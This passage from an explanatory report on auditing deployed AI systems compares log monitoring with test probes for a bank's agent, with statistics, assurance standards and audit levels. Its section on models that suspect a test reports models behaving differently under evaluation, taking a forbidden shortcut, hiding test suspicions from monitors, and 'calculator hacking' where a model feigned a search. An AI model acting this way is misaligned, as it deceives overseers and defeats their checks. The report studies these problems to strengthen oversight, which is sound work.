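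In experiments on three data sets, the researchers audited 10% of the cases. Simple linear models left very little room for change on the two larger data sets, while the most flexible models left room for almost the full range of change on two of the three. A bank could therefore make its scoring model easier to audit by committing to a simple type of model, if the auditor can confirm that the bank keeps the commitment. For flexible models, the auditor needs other evidence that the model is still the same, such as results from the model substitution tests already described.

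### Models that suspect a test

A model's answer depends on its weights, its input and chance. It can respond differently to a probe than to a customer's request only if the inputs differ. The bank's scoring model receives a short list of facts about each applicant, so an invented applicant with the same facts gets the same score. The service agent receives a conversation, an account history and the results of its look-ups, and any of these may look artificial in a test.

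Language models can notice signs that they are being tested. Anthropic found that its model Claude Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be under test in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The share was higher in some of the most safety-critical scenarios, such as those about resisting shutdown.

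A model may behave as usual even when it suspects it is being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, whereas Volkswagen's cars did better in theirs. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured substantially improved its results, and telling it a false purpose for the test made them substantially worse.

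A small experiment with a newer model gave a different result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a forum post, peralice gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs. The share fell to 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the findings very tentative, and they come from a single task. The added sentence also hinted at what the test measured, so the result may not contradict Hsu and Arnesen's.

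Researchers often learn that a model suspects it is being tested by reading its reasoning, the text it writes before it answers. That evidence may become less reliable. Apollo Research expects more capable models to be better at hiding such suspicions. In December 2026, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported that several of the properties that allow monitors to catch a misbehaving model are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than expected. If a model's reasoning doesn't mention a test, an auditor should therefore not conclude that the model mistook the test input for real use.

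Testers can make their probes more realistic. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, simulated the work of a research assistant at an AI company. Four models did little better than chance at telling these test runs from real deployment data. The bank could run the same check on its scenario probes before it relies on them. It could also send each probe with and without a note that it is a test. Different results would show that the agent reacts to such notes, but even if the results were the same, the agent might still react to subtler signs.

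The bank can also compare its probes with its log. Suppose the agent receives 1,000 probes that ask for another customer's balance and never reveals one. The log contains 2,000 similar requests from real customers, and the agent revealed a balance in 6 of them, or 0.3%. If the agent revealed balances to probes at the same rate, the chance of seeing no violation in 1,000 probes would be only about 5%. The agent may be responding to something that marks the probes as tests, or the real requests may have been more persuasive. The bank can test the second explanation by copying the wording of those six conversations into new probes.

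## What each method can detect, alone and together

In the bank-balance example, 1,000 probes found no violations, but the log contained six. For other rules, probes are the better source. The table below covers the bank's five rules. It assumes an accurate log, a 30-day deadline for complaints and approval rates counted by calendar quarter.

| Rule | Passive monitoring | Active probing |
|---|---|---|
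| Consent | Detectable: the log holds both the ad and the missing opt-in | Only by luck or with many probes: the violations may occur in situations that nobody scripted |
| Complaint | Detectable: the file still has no answer when the deadline passes | Only by luck or with many probes: each probe tests a single complaint |
| Approval-rate | Detectable: the bank counts every decision in the quarter | Undetectable: the rule concerns real applicants, and the tester invents the ones in the probes |
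| Matched-applicant | Only by luck: the log must happen to contain near-twins with different decisions | Detectable: the tester creates the twin |
| Approved-version | Undetectable from inputs and outputs alone; detectable if each answer carries a fingerprint of the weights | Only with much data: the tester compares many answers statistically and may miss a small change |

The approval-rate entry would change if the rule limited the model's underlying tendency, which takes many thousands of decisions per group to estimate.

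The methods also differ in how soon they can give a result and in what access they require:

| Rule | Speed with logs | Access for logs | Speed with probes | Access for probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Seconds after the email | Emails and opt-in records | As long as the script runs, often weeks | A customer account |
| Complaint | When the deadline passes | Complaint files and replies | 30 days after the probe | A customer account |
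| Approval-rate | End of the quarter | Final decisions and each applicant's group | No result | None helps |
| Matched-applicant | When a near-twin applies, perhaps never | Full applications and decisions | The same day | Permission to submit invented applications |
| Approved-version | With each answer | A fingerprint from the developer | At the next scheduled test | The public interface, plus saved answers or a trusted copy |

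The table doesn't show that probing can be faster than reading logs. If the bank changes its agent on Monday, a tester can start the withdrawn-consent scenario that evening, while the log may contain no such case for weeks.

### How many violations a clean result allows

Suppose the bank sends n independent probes and none reveals a violation. As with matched pairs, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the true rate of violations. Setting that chance to 5% gives

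p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A higher rate would have produced at least one violation more than 95% of the time. The bank can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule, for n above 30, to surgeons who reported a series of operations without a single death.

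Ten thousand clean probes put the violation rate below 0.03%. If the agent handles a million interactions a day, that still allows 300 violations a day. Reducing the limit to 3 a day would take a million clean probes. The log gains that many interactions every day anyway, so searching the log is usually more practical for very rare violations, as long as the labeller can recognise them.

As long as every probe is clean, the bank can recalculate this limit daily without the usual correction for repeated checks. A clean run of 20,000 probes includes a clean run of the first 10,000, so later checks don't add to the chance of a false claim. Once a violation turns up, the bank needs a different method, such as a confidence sequence, to estimate the rate.

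If the judge of the answers recognises only a fraction r of violations (its recall), the limit rises to about 3/(rn). With a recall of 80%, it rises from 300 a day to 375.

An audit for unknown kinds of violation may need several examples to detect a pattern. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a search for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 items of real ChatGPT traffic. The researchers assumed that their audit would detect any kind that appeared at least 10 times, and they allowed for up to 10 kinds. With these assumptions, the lowest rate they could rule out was 0.00286%, nearly seven times the 3/n figure.

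#### When the probes do not resemble real use

The bound comes from fields where a single failure can be serious. Engineers ran 5,000 simulated emergencies on the computer-based protection system of the British nuclear power station Sizewell B, to support a claim that it would fail at most once in 1,000 real ones. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) describes this case and lists the assumptions that the safety standard IEC 61508 attaches to such claims. The tests must have the same distribution as real use and be independent of each other, failures must be reliably detected, and there must be more than 100 tests, all without failure. If a test fails, the engineers have to correct the software and start the tests again.

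The tests must be independent, which rules out easy ways to reach a large n. If a scoring model always gives the same answer to the same application, submitting that application 10,000 times counts as only one test.

Test results can be even more misleading when the test inputs don't match real use. Bishop and Povyakalo give an example of 3,000 tests with no failures, divided among five classes of input in proportion to how often each class is expected to occur. The rarest class gets six tests, or 0.2% of the total. If the expected proportions are right, the failure rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence.

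Suppose the rare class turns out to make up 10.2% of real use. For the bank, this class might be customers who withdraw consent and then ask about mortgages, which could become much more common if interest rates rise. Six clean tests cannot rule out a 39% failure rate in that class, since (1 − 0.39)⁶ is about 5%. The upper limit on the whole system's failure rate is therefore 10.2% of 39%, or about 4%. This limit has risen 40-fold, although neither the system nor the test results have changed.

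The bank can fix this with relatively few extra tests, but only for classes it knows exist. In the same example, 300 extra tests of the rare class would keep the limit at or below about 0.22%, even if some other class grew by 10 percentage points instead. With 300 extra tests of every class, the original 0.1% limit would hold whichever class grew by that much.

### Do two clean results prove compliance?

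Suppose the bank argues that the log shows no violation and the probes show none, so the system complies. The argument relies on six premises:

1. The property captures the policy.
2. The log is complete and true.
3. The labeller would have recognised a violation.
4. The probes cover the inputs that matter.
5. The system answers probes as it answers customers.
6. Nothing has changed since the checks.

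Neither method can test whether the property captures the policy, because both only check behaviour against that property. For example, US courts use a tool called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that the tool's false positive rate was higher for Black defendants, meaning that among defendants who did not reoffend, it more often rated Black defendants high-risk. The developer replied that the scores were calibrated, so a given score meant about the same risk in each group. According to Vadlamani and colleagues, an auditing tool confirmed both claims. People who know the policy and its purpose have to decide which definition of fairness the courts should use, because more data could not settle it.

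Probes can test the log and the labeller, because the tester knows what she sent and what came back. If a fictitious customer receives an ad by email, the log should contain that email, and the labeller should mark it as an ad. The test covers only the routes that probes take, so it would miss ads that a marketing employee sends from a separate account.

The bank can in turn use the log to check the probes' coverage. If 12% of customers' conversations are in Turkish but only 0.5% of the probes are, the bank knows to add more Turkish probes. But the log contains only situations that have already occurred, so it can't show that the probes cover new ones. The log can also help check whether the system treats probes and customers alike, as in the comparison of bank balances, though a difference may have an innocent cause.

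Either method can detect some changes since the last check. The log should record each new model and configuration version, and repeated probes can reveal a change that nobody recorded. But a system's violation rate can change even if its version stays the same. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that the rates of many kinds of misbehaviour varied more while one ChatGPT model was in use than between that model and the next. Updates to the model's instructions and changes in what users asked may each explain part of this.

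Even if all six premises hold, the conclusion is too strong. It would be more accurate to conclude that the system has complied so far and that violations of the kinds tested are probably rarer than some stated rate.

#### How doubts add up

Suppose the bank is 95% sure of each premise. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all six premises hold is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. If the doubts are related in the least favourable way, it is 70%. If a premise is false, the two clean results no longer support the conclusion, though the system may still comply with the rule.

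Could the bank make up for such doubts by claiming less than its evidence suggests? Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, examine this kind of reasoning. An assessor who is 99% confident that a system fails less than once in 100,000 uses might treat 1 in 1,000 as a safe figure. But if nothing is known about the remaining 1%, it could include a system that fails every time. With a doubt of x and a claimed rate of y, the chance that the next use fails could be as high as

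x + (1 − x)y

which is slightly over 1% here, ten times the supposedly safe figure. Bishop and colleagues call this kind of caution "very unforgiving", at least until a long record of operation without failure adds to the evidence.

By the same formula, if the bank thinks there is a 5% chance that the agent treats probes differently from customers, raising the number of clean probes from 10,000 to 100,000 barely changes the worst case. Comparing the agent's answers to probes with its answers to customers would help more.

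### Using logs and probes together

Few researchers have tested combinations of the two methods, and no published study appears to have run both on one live system and counted which violations each found. Monitoring research generally covers only parts of a system. Naveed and colleagues divided a machine-learning system into five layers, from data preparation to the business application, and found no source that covers monitoring of all five. The sources they reviewed check compliance mainly through fixed rules and log inspection.

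#### Logs that suggest where to probe

The best-tested combination is OpenAI's replay of logged conversations. OpenAI cuts each conversation off after a user message, has a new model write the next reply, and judges that reply. A bank could send the same truncated conversations to its live agent.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compares replaying conversations with using a set of difficult prompts that had provoked bad answers in the past. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of these cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. For the newest model, however, replay was no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would match the previous model's.

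The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test environment and the live system. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. A bank that replays conversations through its live agent would avoid many of these differences, but not all. For example, a customer may have closed an account since the original conversation, which would change the result of the agent's look-up.

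Replayed conversations also look more like real use than conventional tests do. When asked to tell tests from real use, a model labeled at least 98.9% of runs from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones.

Outsiders without access to private logs can use published conversations instead. The researchers replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. In 63.9% of comparisons, the replays correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often, which is better than guessing. The estimated rates were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's own recent data.

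Logs can also reveal kinds of violation that nobody thought to test for. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to find them from users' responses. At the bank, a reply such as "I never signed up for this" could lead staff to an unlawful ad, and they could then write probes that recreate the situation. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar sequence at the company, where a new model built for long tasks failed during staff use in ways that existing tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests from those failures and added monitoring of whole runs before it restored limited access.

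#### Probes that test the log

The bank can use its register of probes to measure how complete its log is. Suppose fictitious customers receive 200 emails and the log contains 194. The log has lost 3% of these emails, and allowing for chance, its overall loss rate is roughly 1% to 6%. If the log contains all 200, the 3/n rule puts the loss rate below 1.5% with 95% confidence, for emails of the kind the probes produce. The tester should also check that the log describes each email correctly.

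#### Logged answers against probed answers

The bank can also resubmit 300 random applications from last week's log to the scoring model. The model always gives the same score to the same application, so each new score should match the logged one. A mismatch means the record is false, the model has changed, or the system treats resubmitted applications differently. The bank can check the version records to narrow down the cause. If all 300 match, the bank can again be 95% confident that at most about 1% of last week's scores would differ on a second submission.

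Garcia Bourrée and colleagues compare answers from an audit interface with those that customers receive. They suggest that regulators monitor lightly and continuously, and run a full comparison only when a pattern looks suspicious. The first few hundred comparisons help most, and gains are small beyond about 1,000. The researchers also want regulators to judge separately whether a system is unfair and whether its provider has manipulated the audit, because the two call for different legal responses.

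### Planting violations to measure recall

Planted violations give only an estimate of a monitor's recall, and the margin of error shrinks as the bank plants more of them. If the monitor reports 80 of 100 planted violations, the 95% confidence interval for its recall is about 71–87%. If it reports 320 of 400, the interval is about 76–84%.

The bank can use this figure to correct its count of real violations. If the monitor found 40 last month and staff confirmed all of them, a recall of 80% means that about 50 occurred. The range from 71% to 87% gives a total between 46 and 56, without accounting for chance variation in the 40 itself.

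The bank tests only the labeller and the rule engine if it plants violations by adding records to a copy of the log. If a tester instead sends an ad through the agent's own mail route to a fictitious customer who never opted in, the bank also tests whether the log records the email.

A probe that tempts the agent to break a rule counts as a planted violation only if the agent doesn't refuse. Kahani and colleagues therefore sort their attack dialogues by outcome, with separate categories for dialogues where the agent itself declined and dialogues where no violation was attempted. If the bank counted these dialogues as missed violations, its estimate of recall would be too low.

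The estimate applies to real violations only if the planted ones resemble them. *NovaFabric* (2026), a design for recording what AI agents do, includes a scanner that removes passwords and other credentials from the records. The scanner found all 14 planted credentials, but its developers had shaped them to match its rules. They point out that the test does not show whether those rules cover the credentials real agents handle. A bank would make the same mistake if the people who wrote its labeller's instructions also wrote the planted ads. Its marketing staff could write them instead, or the bank could adapt ads it has sent.

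The bank also needs clean cases to measure the false-alarm rate. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) tests monitors on 120 synthetic sets of financial audit documents, 100 with one planted error each and 20 with none. The sets with errors were statistically indistinguishable from the clean ones. Establishing this required both known errors and a clean group.

Real violations found in some other way avoid the problem of resemblance. If customer complaints reveal 20 unlawful ads, 16 of which the monitor had already reported, the monitor's estimated recall is again 80%, although with so few cases the range is 58–92%. The estimate will be too high if customers mostly complain about blatant violations, which are also the easiest for the labeller to recognise.

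## How monitoring relates to audit and assurance

The bank can estimate its monitor's recall and correct its violation count without outside help, and that may be enough for its own managers. But if the agent also emails customers offers from a furniture retailer, the retailer would share the blame for any unlawful ad. Assurance is meant for parties like this retailer, which can't read the bank's logs and would otherwise have to trust the bank's figures.

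### The parts of an assurance engagement

*ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), is the general international standard for assurance on anything other than past financial results. *Proposed ISAE 3000* explains that the board wanted a standard flexible enough for a broad range of subjects. It can therefore apply to claims about an AI system as well as claims about carbon emissions.

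A standard for sustainability reports, which TaxGuru reproduces, sets out the idea. A practitioner gathers enough suitable evidence to express a conclusion about how something measures up against criteria. The conclusion should give more confidence to intended users other than the party responsible for the subject. For the consent rule, the parts might be:

| Part | In the bank's case |
|---|---|
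| Responsible party | The bank's management, which has to keep the rule |
| Statement | "From 1 January to 31 March, our agent sent no marketing email before we had recorded the customer's consent" |
| Criteria | The consent rule, with written definitions of "marketing email" and "consent" |
| Evidence | Logs, consent records, the mail provider's delivery list and the results of tests |
| Practitioner | An auditor who is independent of the bank |
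| Intended user | The retailer |

A monitor applies the criteria and produces evidence. It can't be the practitioner, because nobody can hold a program liable for a wrong conclusion.

Few accountants can judge a labeller, so the auditor will probably bring in a machine-learning specialist. The IAASB (2026) amended ISAE 3000 after a project on the use of external experts. The amendments apply to engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

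### Reasonable and limited assurance

ISAE 3000 recognises two levels of assurance. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute. Limited assurance takes less work and leaves a greater risk that the auditor has missed something. The two also lead to different forms of conclusion, as the Kenyan accountancy institute explains in *ISSA 5000 Bulletin 1* (2025), a guide to the assurance of sustainability reports. Reasonable assurance ends in a positive statement and limited assurance in a negative one. For the bank, the two might read:

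- Reasonable: "In our opinion, the bank's statement is correct in all material respects."
- Limited: "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the bank's statement is materially wrong."

Neither reasonable nor limited assurance has a fixed probability, so the retailer shouldn't read "reasonable assurance" as 95% confidence. It should read a limited assurance report with particular care, since the auditor may have found few problems because they examined little evidence.

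### Tests of controls and substantive tests

An auditor can test the controls the bank uses to prevent violations, or she can look for the violations themselves. In a test of controls, she might check whether the monitor judged every email before it was sent. In a substantive test, she takes emails from the records and checks whether each customer had consented.

Testing the controls and examining the records can give different results. The monitor may have checked every email but mistakenly classified some ads as bank statements. It may also have been switched off for a week in which the agent happened to send no unlawful ads. Auditors usually do both, because they can examine fewer records when the controls test well.

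Control reports also differ in the time they cover. SOC 2 is a US type of report on the controls that companies providing services to others, such as cloud providers, have for security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. According to the Journal of Accountancy, it contains management's assertion about its controls and an accountant's opinion. Reports that also cover whether the controls worked list the accountant's tests and results. KirkpatrickPrice's *What is a SOC 2 Audit?* explains that a Type I report assesses the design of the controls on a specific date, while a Type II report also covers how they operated over a period.

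If the bank first turns on its monitor on 28 March, a Type I report dated 31 March could find the monitor well designed, even though nobody had checked the ads from January, February and most of March. A Type II report covering the quarter would reveal the gap.

The bank might ask the developer of its rented model for such a report. A good one would provide evidence about matters like who can access customer data. It would not cover the bank's approval-rate rule, because none of the five subjects includes unequal treatment.

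### Where a monitor fits

How much an outsider can learn from a monitor depends on who runs it and who has tested it:

| Activity | What it is in an audit | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's monitor checks each email | A control of the bank's | Nothing for outsiders until somebody independent tests it |
| The bank hands over the monitor's report for the quarter | Evidence that the bank produced | As much as the auditor's tests of the monitor justify |
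| The auditor runs her own labeller and rules over the log | A substantive test | A conclusion about the logged emails, if the log is complete |
| The auditor sends probes | A test of the auditor's own | A conclusion about how the system treats such inputs |

Auditors already have a routine for checking reports generated by a client's software, which the accounting firm BDO describes in *IT Audit Considerations for Information Produced by the Entity (IPE)*. They trace items from the source records to the report to check whether it is complete, and from the report back to the source records to check whether it is accurate. They also recalculate the important figures and find out whether the report or the query behind it changed during the period being audited.

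An auditor can easily check the accuracy of a monitor's list of alarms by reading the emails that caused them. Checking that the list is complete is harder, because she needs violations that she knows about independently of the monitor, such as planted ones.

The auditor's probes have the same limits as the bank's own, but they also test the bank's controls. If the agent tries to send an unlawful ad to a fictitious customer, the auditor can see whether the monitor stops it.

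### An audit programme for the consent rule

Suppose the agent sent 30,000 emails in the quarter, 6,000 of them to customers who had no consent on record at the time. The retailer wants reasonable assurance. The auditor might work as follows:

1. **Criteria.** She compares the monitor's formula with the written rule and checks that it covers withdrawals. The bank's statement claims that there were no violations at all, so she also asks whether a single unlawful ad would matter to the retailer.
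2. **Completeness of the log.** She gets the delivery list straight from the mail provider and matches message numbers in both directions. She then searches the bank's payments for other mailing services, and compares the log's hash codes with those that an outside party holds.
3. **Consent records.** She traces a sample of opt-ins back to the forms that customers submitted.
4. **The monitor.** She reads its release records, samples emails and checks that the monitor recorded a verdict on each before it left.
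5. **Probes.** With management's permission, but without warning the team that runs the agent, she opens accounts for fictitious customers. Some never opt in and others opt in and withdraw. All of them ask about mortgages.
6. **The emails themselves.** She looks for ads among the 6,000 emails to customers without consent. If the consent records are right, every violation must be there.

Step 3 can reveal unexpected problems. In *Taming Unruly Data to Improve Compliance*, the professional association ISACA describes a bank that reused customer numbers after accounts closed. A monitor that looks up consent by customer number could then mistake the previous holder's opt-in for the new customer's.

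If the auditor samples 59 emails in step 4 and none is missing a verdict, she can be 95% confident that the monitor skipped at most 5% of emails, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. If one verdict is missing, she needs a total sample of 93 with no other verdicts missing to support the same claim. If the bank replaced the labeller on 10 February, January's results are weak evidence about March, so she needs separate samples from before and after the change.

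Sampling doesn't work well for step 6. If she reads a random 300 of the 6,000 emails and finds no ads, up to about 60 of the 6,000 (1%) could still be ads, so she can't say there were none. Reading all 6,000 is practical, since at 20 seconds per email it takes about 33 hours. For limited assurance, she might only interview staff, review the monitor's report and read a few dozen emails.

Suppose the auditor finds two unlawful ads that the monitor missed. The bank's statement is false, but the bank can correct it to say that the agent sent two unlawful ads. The auditor can then give a favourable opinion on the corrected statement, even though the bank violated its rule. The retailer therefore has to read the statement as well as the opinion. An auditor can also measure compliance herself instead of checking a statement, which ISAE 3000 calls a direct engagement.

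### Earlier attempts to audit live systems

Accountants faced similar problems when companies replaced paper ledgers with computers. One solution was the integrated test facility, in which the auditor enters transactions for an invented branch or customer among the real ones and compares the results with figures calculated beforehand. Someone has to remove the test entries afterwards, as with probes of an AI system. The bank in ISACA's case study had thousands of fictitious records, created for testing and other purposes, among its valid ones.

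Another answer was to put the auditor's own code into the company's software. Groomer and Murthy call such code an embedded audit module in *Continuous Auditing of Database Applications* (2018, first published in 1989). The module continuously captures information that matters to an audit, which for an AI system would be called passive monitoring. Groomer and Murthy built modules in INGRESS, an early relational database, with a separate interface through which the auditor could read the stored information. Auditors could use the modules for both substantive tests and tests of controls, then called compliance tests.

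#### The Bell Labs system

AT&T Bell Laboratories built a tool to help the phone company's internal auditors check large real-time systems that kept no paper records. *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (Vasarhelyi and Halper, 2018, reprinted from 1991) describes how the tool collected key measurements from those systems and displayed them on an auditor's workstation.

Bell Labs at first avoided embedding code in the application it audited. Vasarhelyi (1996), in *The CPAS / CCM Experiences*, recalls that the only change to the application was an instruction to send the auditors copies of its ordinary reports. Embedded code can slow down a live system, so he advised companies to wait for a planned upgrade before installing it.

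The system raised an alarm if any measurement exceeded its standard. It also checked relations between measurements, such as whether the amount billed matched the invoices received, after allowing for those rejected or held back. In one of Vasarhelyi's illustrations, call records arrive on tapes. On average, 2.3 tapes make one data set of 130,000 messages, so 23 tapes should yield about 1.3 million. A much lower count may mean that some calls were lost before billing.

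Tests that auditors used to run once a year could now run daily. The project tried its prototype on two very large financial systems and met several difficulties:

- Most organisations probably lacked the data and experience to decide how large a deviation should trigger an alarm.
- Knowledge of how the audited systems worked was scattered among manuals, charts, managers and auditors, which made the start expensive.
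- The builders did very little to validate the rules they put into the system.
- Some auditors, used to working from a few days of data, disliked the idea.

Vasarhelyi also warned that automation removes the human supervisor's "sniff test", the ability to notice a very unusual transaction that no rule describes.

#### Why outside auditors held back

Bell Labs tested the system for four years but never put it into regular use, according to *The Never Ending Audit* (2002), an article in the magazine *CFO*. Vasarhelyi told the magazine that critics inside the company had objected, "This is not auditing, it's monitoring."

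Some supporters of the technology wanted the software to shut down a transaction system when it found a serious violation. But an outside auditor whose software stops payments is operating one of the company's controls, and at the end of the year she would have to judge her own work. Companies' internal audit departments adopted such tools first for this reason, and because companies hesitated to let outsiders install software that they didn't fully understand.

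Others doubted that the tools would catch the worst cases. A consultant at PricewaterhouseCoopers said that a dishonest chief executive could have a transaction taken out of the system. Another said that accounts depend on judgements and estimates that people make afterwards, which no software can check in real time.

Internal auditors kept pursuing continuous auditing, which the Institute of Internal Auditors' *GTAG 3 Continuous Auditing* describes as a move from periodic checks on samples to ongoing checks on a larger share of transactions. People who monitor AI agents now face nearly the same problems: thresholds that nobody knows how to set, rules that nobody has validated, and actions that bypass the log. Their work is harder in one respect, because an invoice total is already a number, while a labeller must decide what an email is about before a monitor can check it.

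### What AI audit proposals take from this

Some proposals use "assurance" for work that an accountant would call a control. McGregor and Hostetler (2023), in *Data-Centric Governance*, define continuous assurance as the continuous verification and validation of a system's governance requirements. They model it on the automatic tests that software engineers run after every change. A verification team keeps its test data secret so that the engineers can't tune the system to pass the tests. This separation is valuable, but if both teams work for the bank, the retailer must still rely on the bank's own account of the results. McGregor and Hostetler also allow an outside auditor to take the verification role.

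In *AuditMAI*, Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues (2024) call a system auditable if an auditor can obtain accurate and relevant evidence to answer concrete questions about it. They worked with small companies that pool health data on a shared platform, where one question was whether the platform had run its consent check during data collection. This tests whether a control ran, so the answer is still "yes" if the check read an outdated consent record. To find out whether anybody's data went into a study without consent, the auditor also needs the data and the consent records.

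#### How fast findings age

An audit of a model can become outdated quickly. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) compare how long three kinds of audit findings stay useful at companies that develop the most advanced models. Findings about a model's behaviour become outdated fastest, because users discover new ways around its safeguards and the model itself changes. Findings about surrounding systems, such as logging and access controls, last longer. Findings about governance, such as who may approve a release, last longest.

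Major releases come roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit could be three releases out of date before the next audit. Gomez and colleagues list continuous auditing as one option, alongside annual, quarterly and ad hoc reviews, and recommend different frequencies for different subjects. The internal auditors they propose would report directly to the board. These auditors would see more than outsiders usually do, but would still be the company's employees or contractors.

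*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar schedule for outside auditors: periodic reviews of slow-moving matters such as safety culture, extra reviews after events such as a release or a serious incident, and automated monitoring of what changes fastest. Each finding would list the assumptions it rests on, such as a model version and a set of safeguards. If any of those assumptions changed materially, the finding would lapse or drop to a lower status until somebody reviewed it.

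For the bank, the list might include the agent's model, its instructions, the labeller's version and the routes by which email can leave. A change to any of them would end the retailer's grounds for assuming that April is like March, though the audit of January to March would still stand. Deciding which changes count is difficult. A corrected spelling mistake in the agent's instructions probably shouldn't cancel a finding, but a new mail tool should. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no agreed threshold.

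#### The four AI Assurance Levels

The same proposal grades audits of leading AI developers into four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Any intentional concealment; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
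| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to internals, samples of logs, staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of good test results | Hidden systems; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to all models, extensive continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
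| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; checks of hardware, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Continuous monitoring begins at AAL-2, where the auditor checks that the company has deployed the same model she examined. The statistical tests for model substitution would work for this check. At AAL-3 she relies on monitoring throughout, so she has to assume that it works as intended. At AAL-4 another team attacks the verification tools.

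Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered the upper two levels not yet feasible. They count the research group METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. They describe most outside assessments up to then as one-off checks, usually done with no more access than an ordinary customer has. They concede that some other fields would not call AAL-1 work an audit.

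An AAL-1 audit covers one system and reveals little about the rest of the company. The higher levels cover more of the company, because a correct finding about one system can mislead. An auditor might clear the bank's service agent while the marketing department runs a second agent she doesn't know about, with its own mailing account.

### Who monitors the monitor?

If a monitor needs testing, then so does the test, and so on without end. This problem is more worrying when the checker is itself an AI model. Vadlamani and colleagues ask "who audits the auditor?" in that case.

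A check can be useful without being certain, so the regress of checks on checks does not make monitoring unworkable. In practice, a second check only has to catch some of what the first one misses, and it need not be another monitor of the same kind. For example, a person can test a labeller without any software by reading 300 emails. Drawing on his experience at Bell Labs, Vasarhelyi recommended several levels of alarm, including minor ones about how the audit system itself is working.

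A second check helps more when its mistakes differ from the monitor's. Suppose the monitor misses 20 of 100 violations, and a second check also misses 20% on its own. If their errors are independent, 4 violations escape both. If half of the 20 are of a kind that neither can recognise, such as ads in Turkish, those 10 escape along with 2 of the other 10, for a total of 12. If both checks use the same labeller, all 20 escape, and adding more copies of it would not catch any of them.

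Checking eventually depends on trusting people and institutions. Brundage and colleagues want a body that inspects the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, like the one that oversees auditors of listed companies in the United States. That body would also have to be trusted. Even AAL-3 assumes that at least one of the auditors is honest and competent.

### Auditors paid by those they audit

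A bank chooses and pays its auditor, so the auditor has a reason to keep the bank happy. Brundage and colleagues point out that barring fees that depend on the result doesn't remove this incentive, because the auditor may still hope for next year's contract. An AI auditor may also depend on the company being audited for access to its systems.

A field experiment suggests that auditors report less truthfully when the companies they audit hire them, and that this problem can be reduced. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and others examined auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat who measured pollution from factories that had hired them. The auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were above it. The researchers then assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked a share of their readings. Those auditors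 reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. Pollution readings are easier to recheck than most claims about AI, so these changes may not work as well for AI audits.

At AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to be paid by someone other than the company they audit. For lower levels, they suggest public disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and limits on how much of an auditor's income comes from one client. Other fields often set that limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees. Such a limit would be hard to meet in AI, where there are few leading developers to audit and many of the experts hold shares in them.

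Monitoring can help an audit a little because its checks, unlike interviews, can be repeated. If the auditor keeps her rules, her labels and the log's hash, someone else can rerun the check and see whether she overlooked anything.

### Missing criteria

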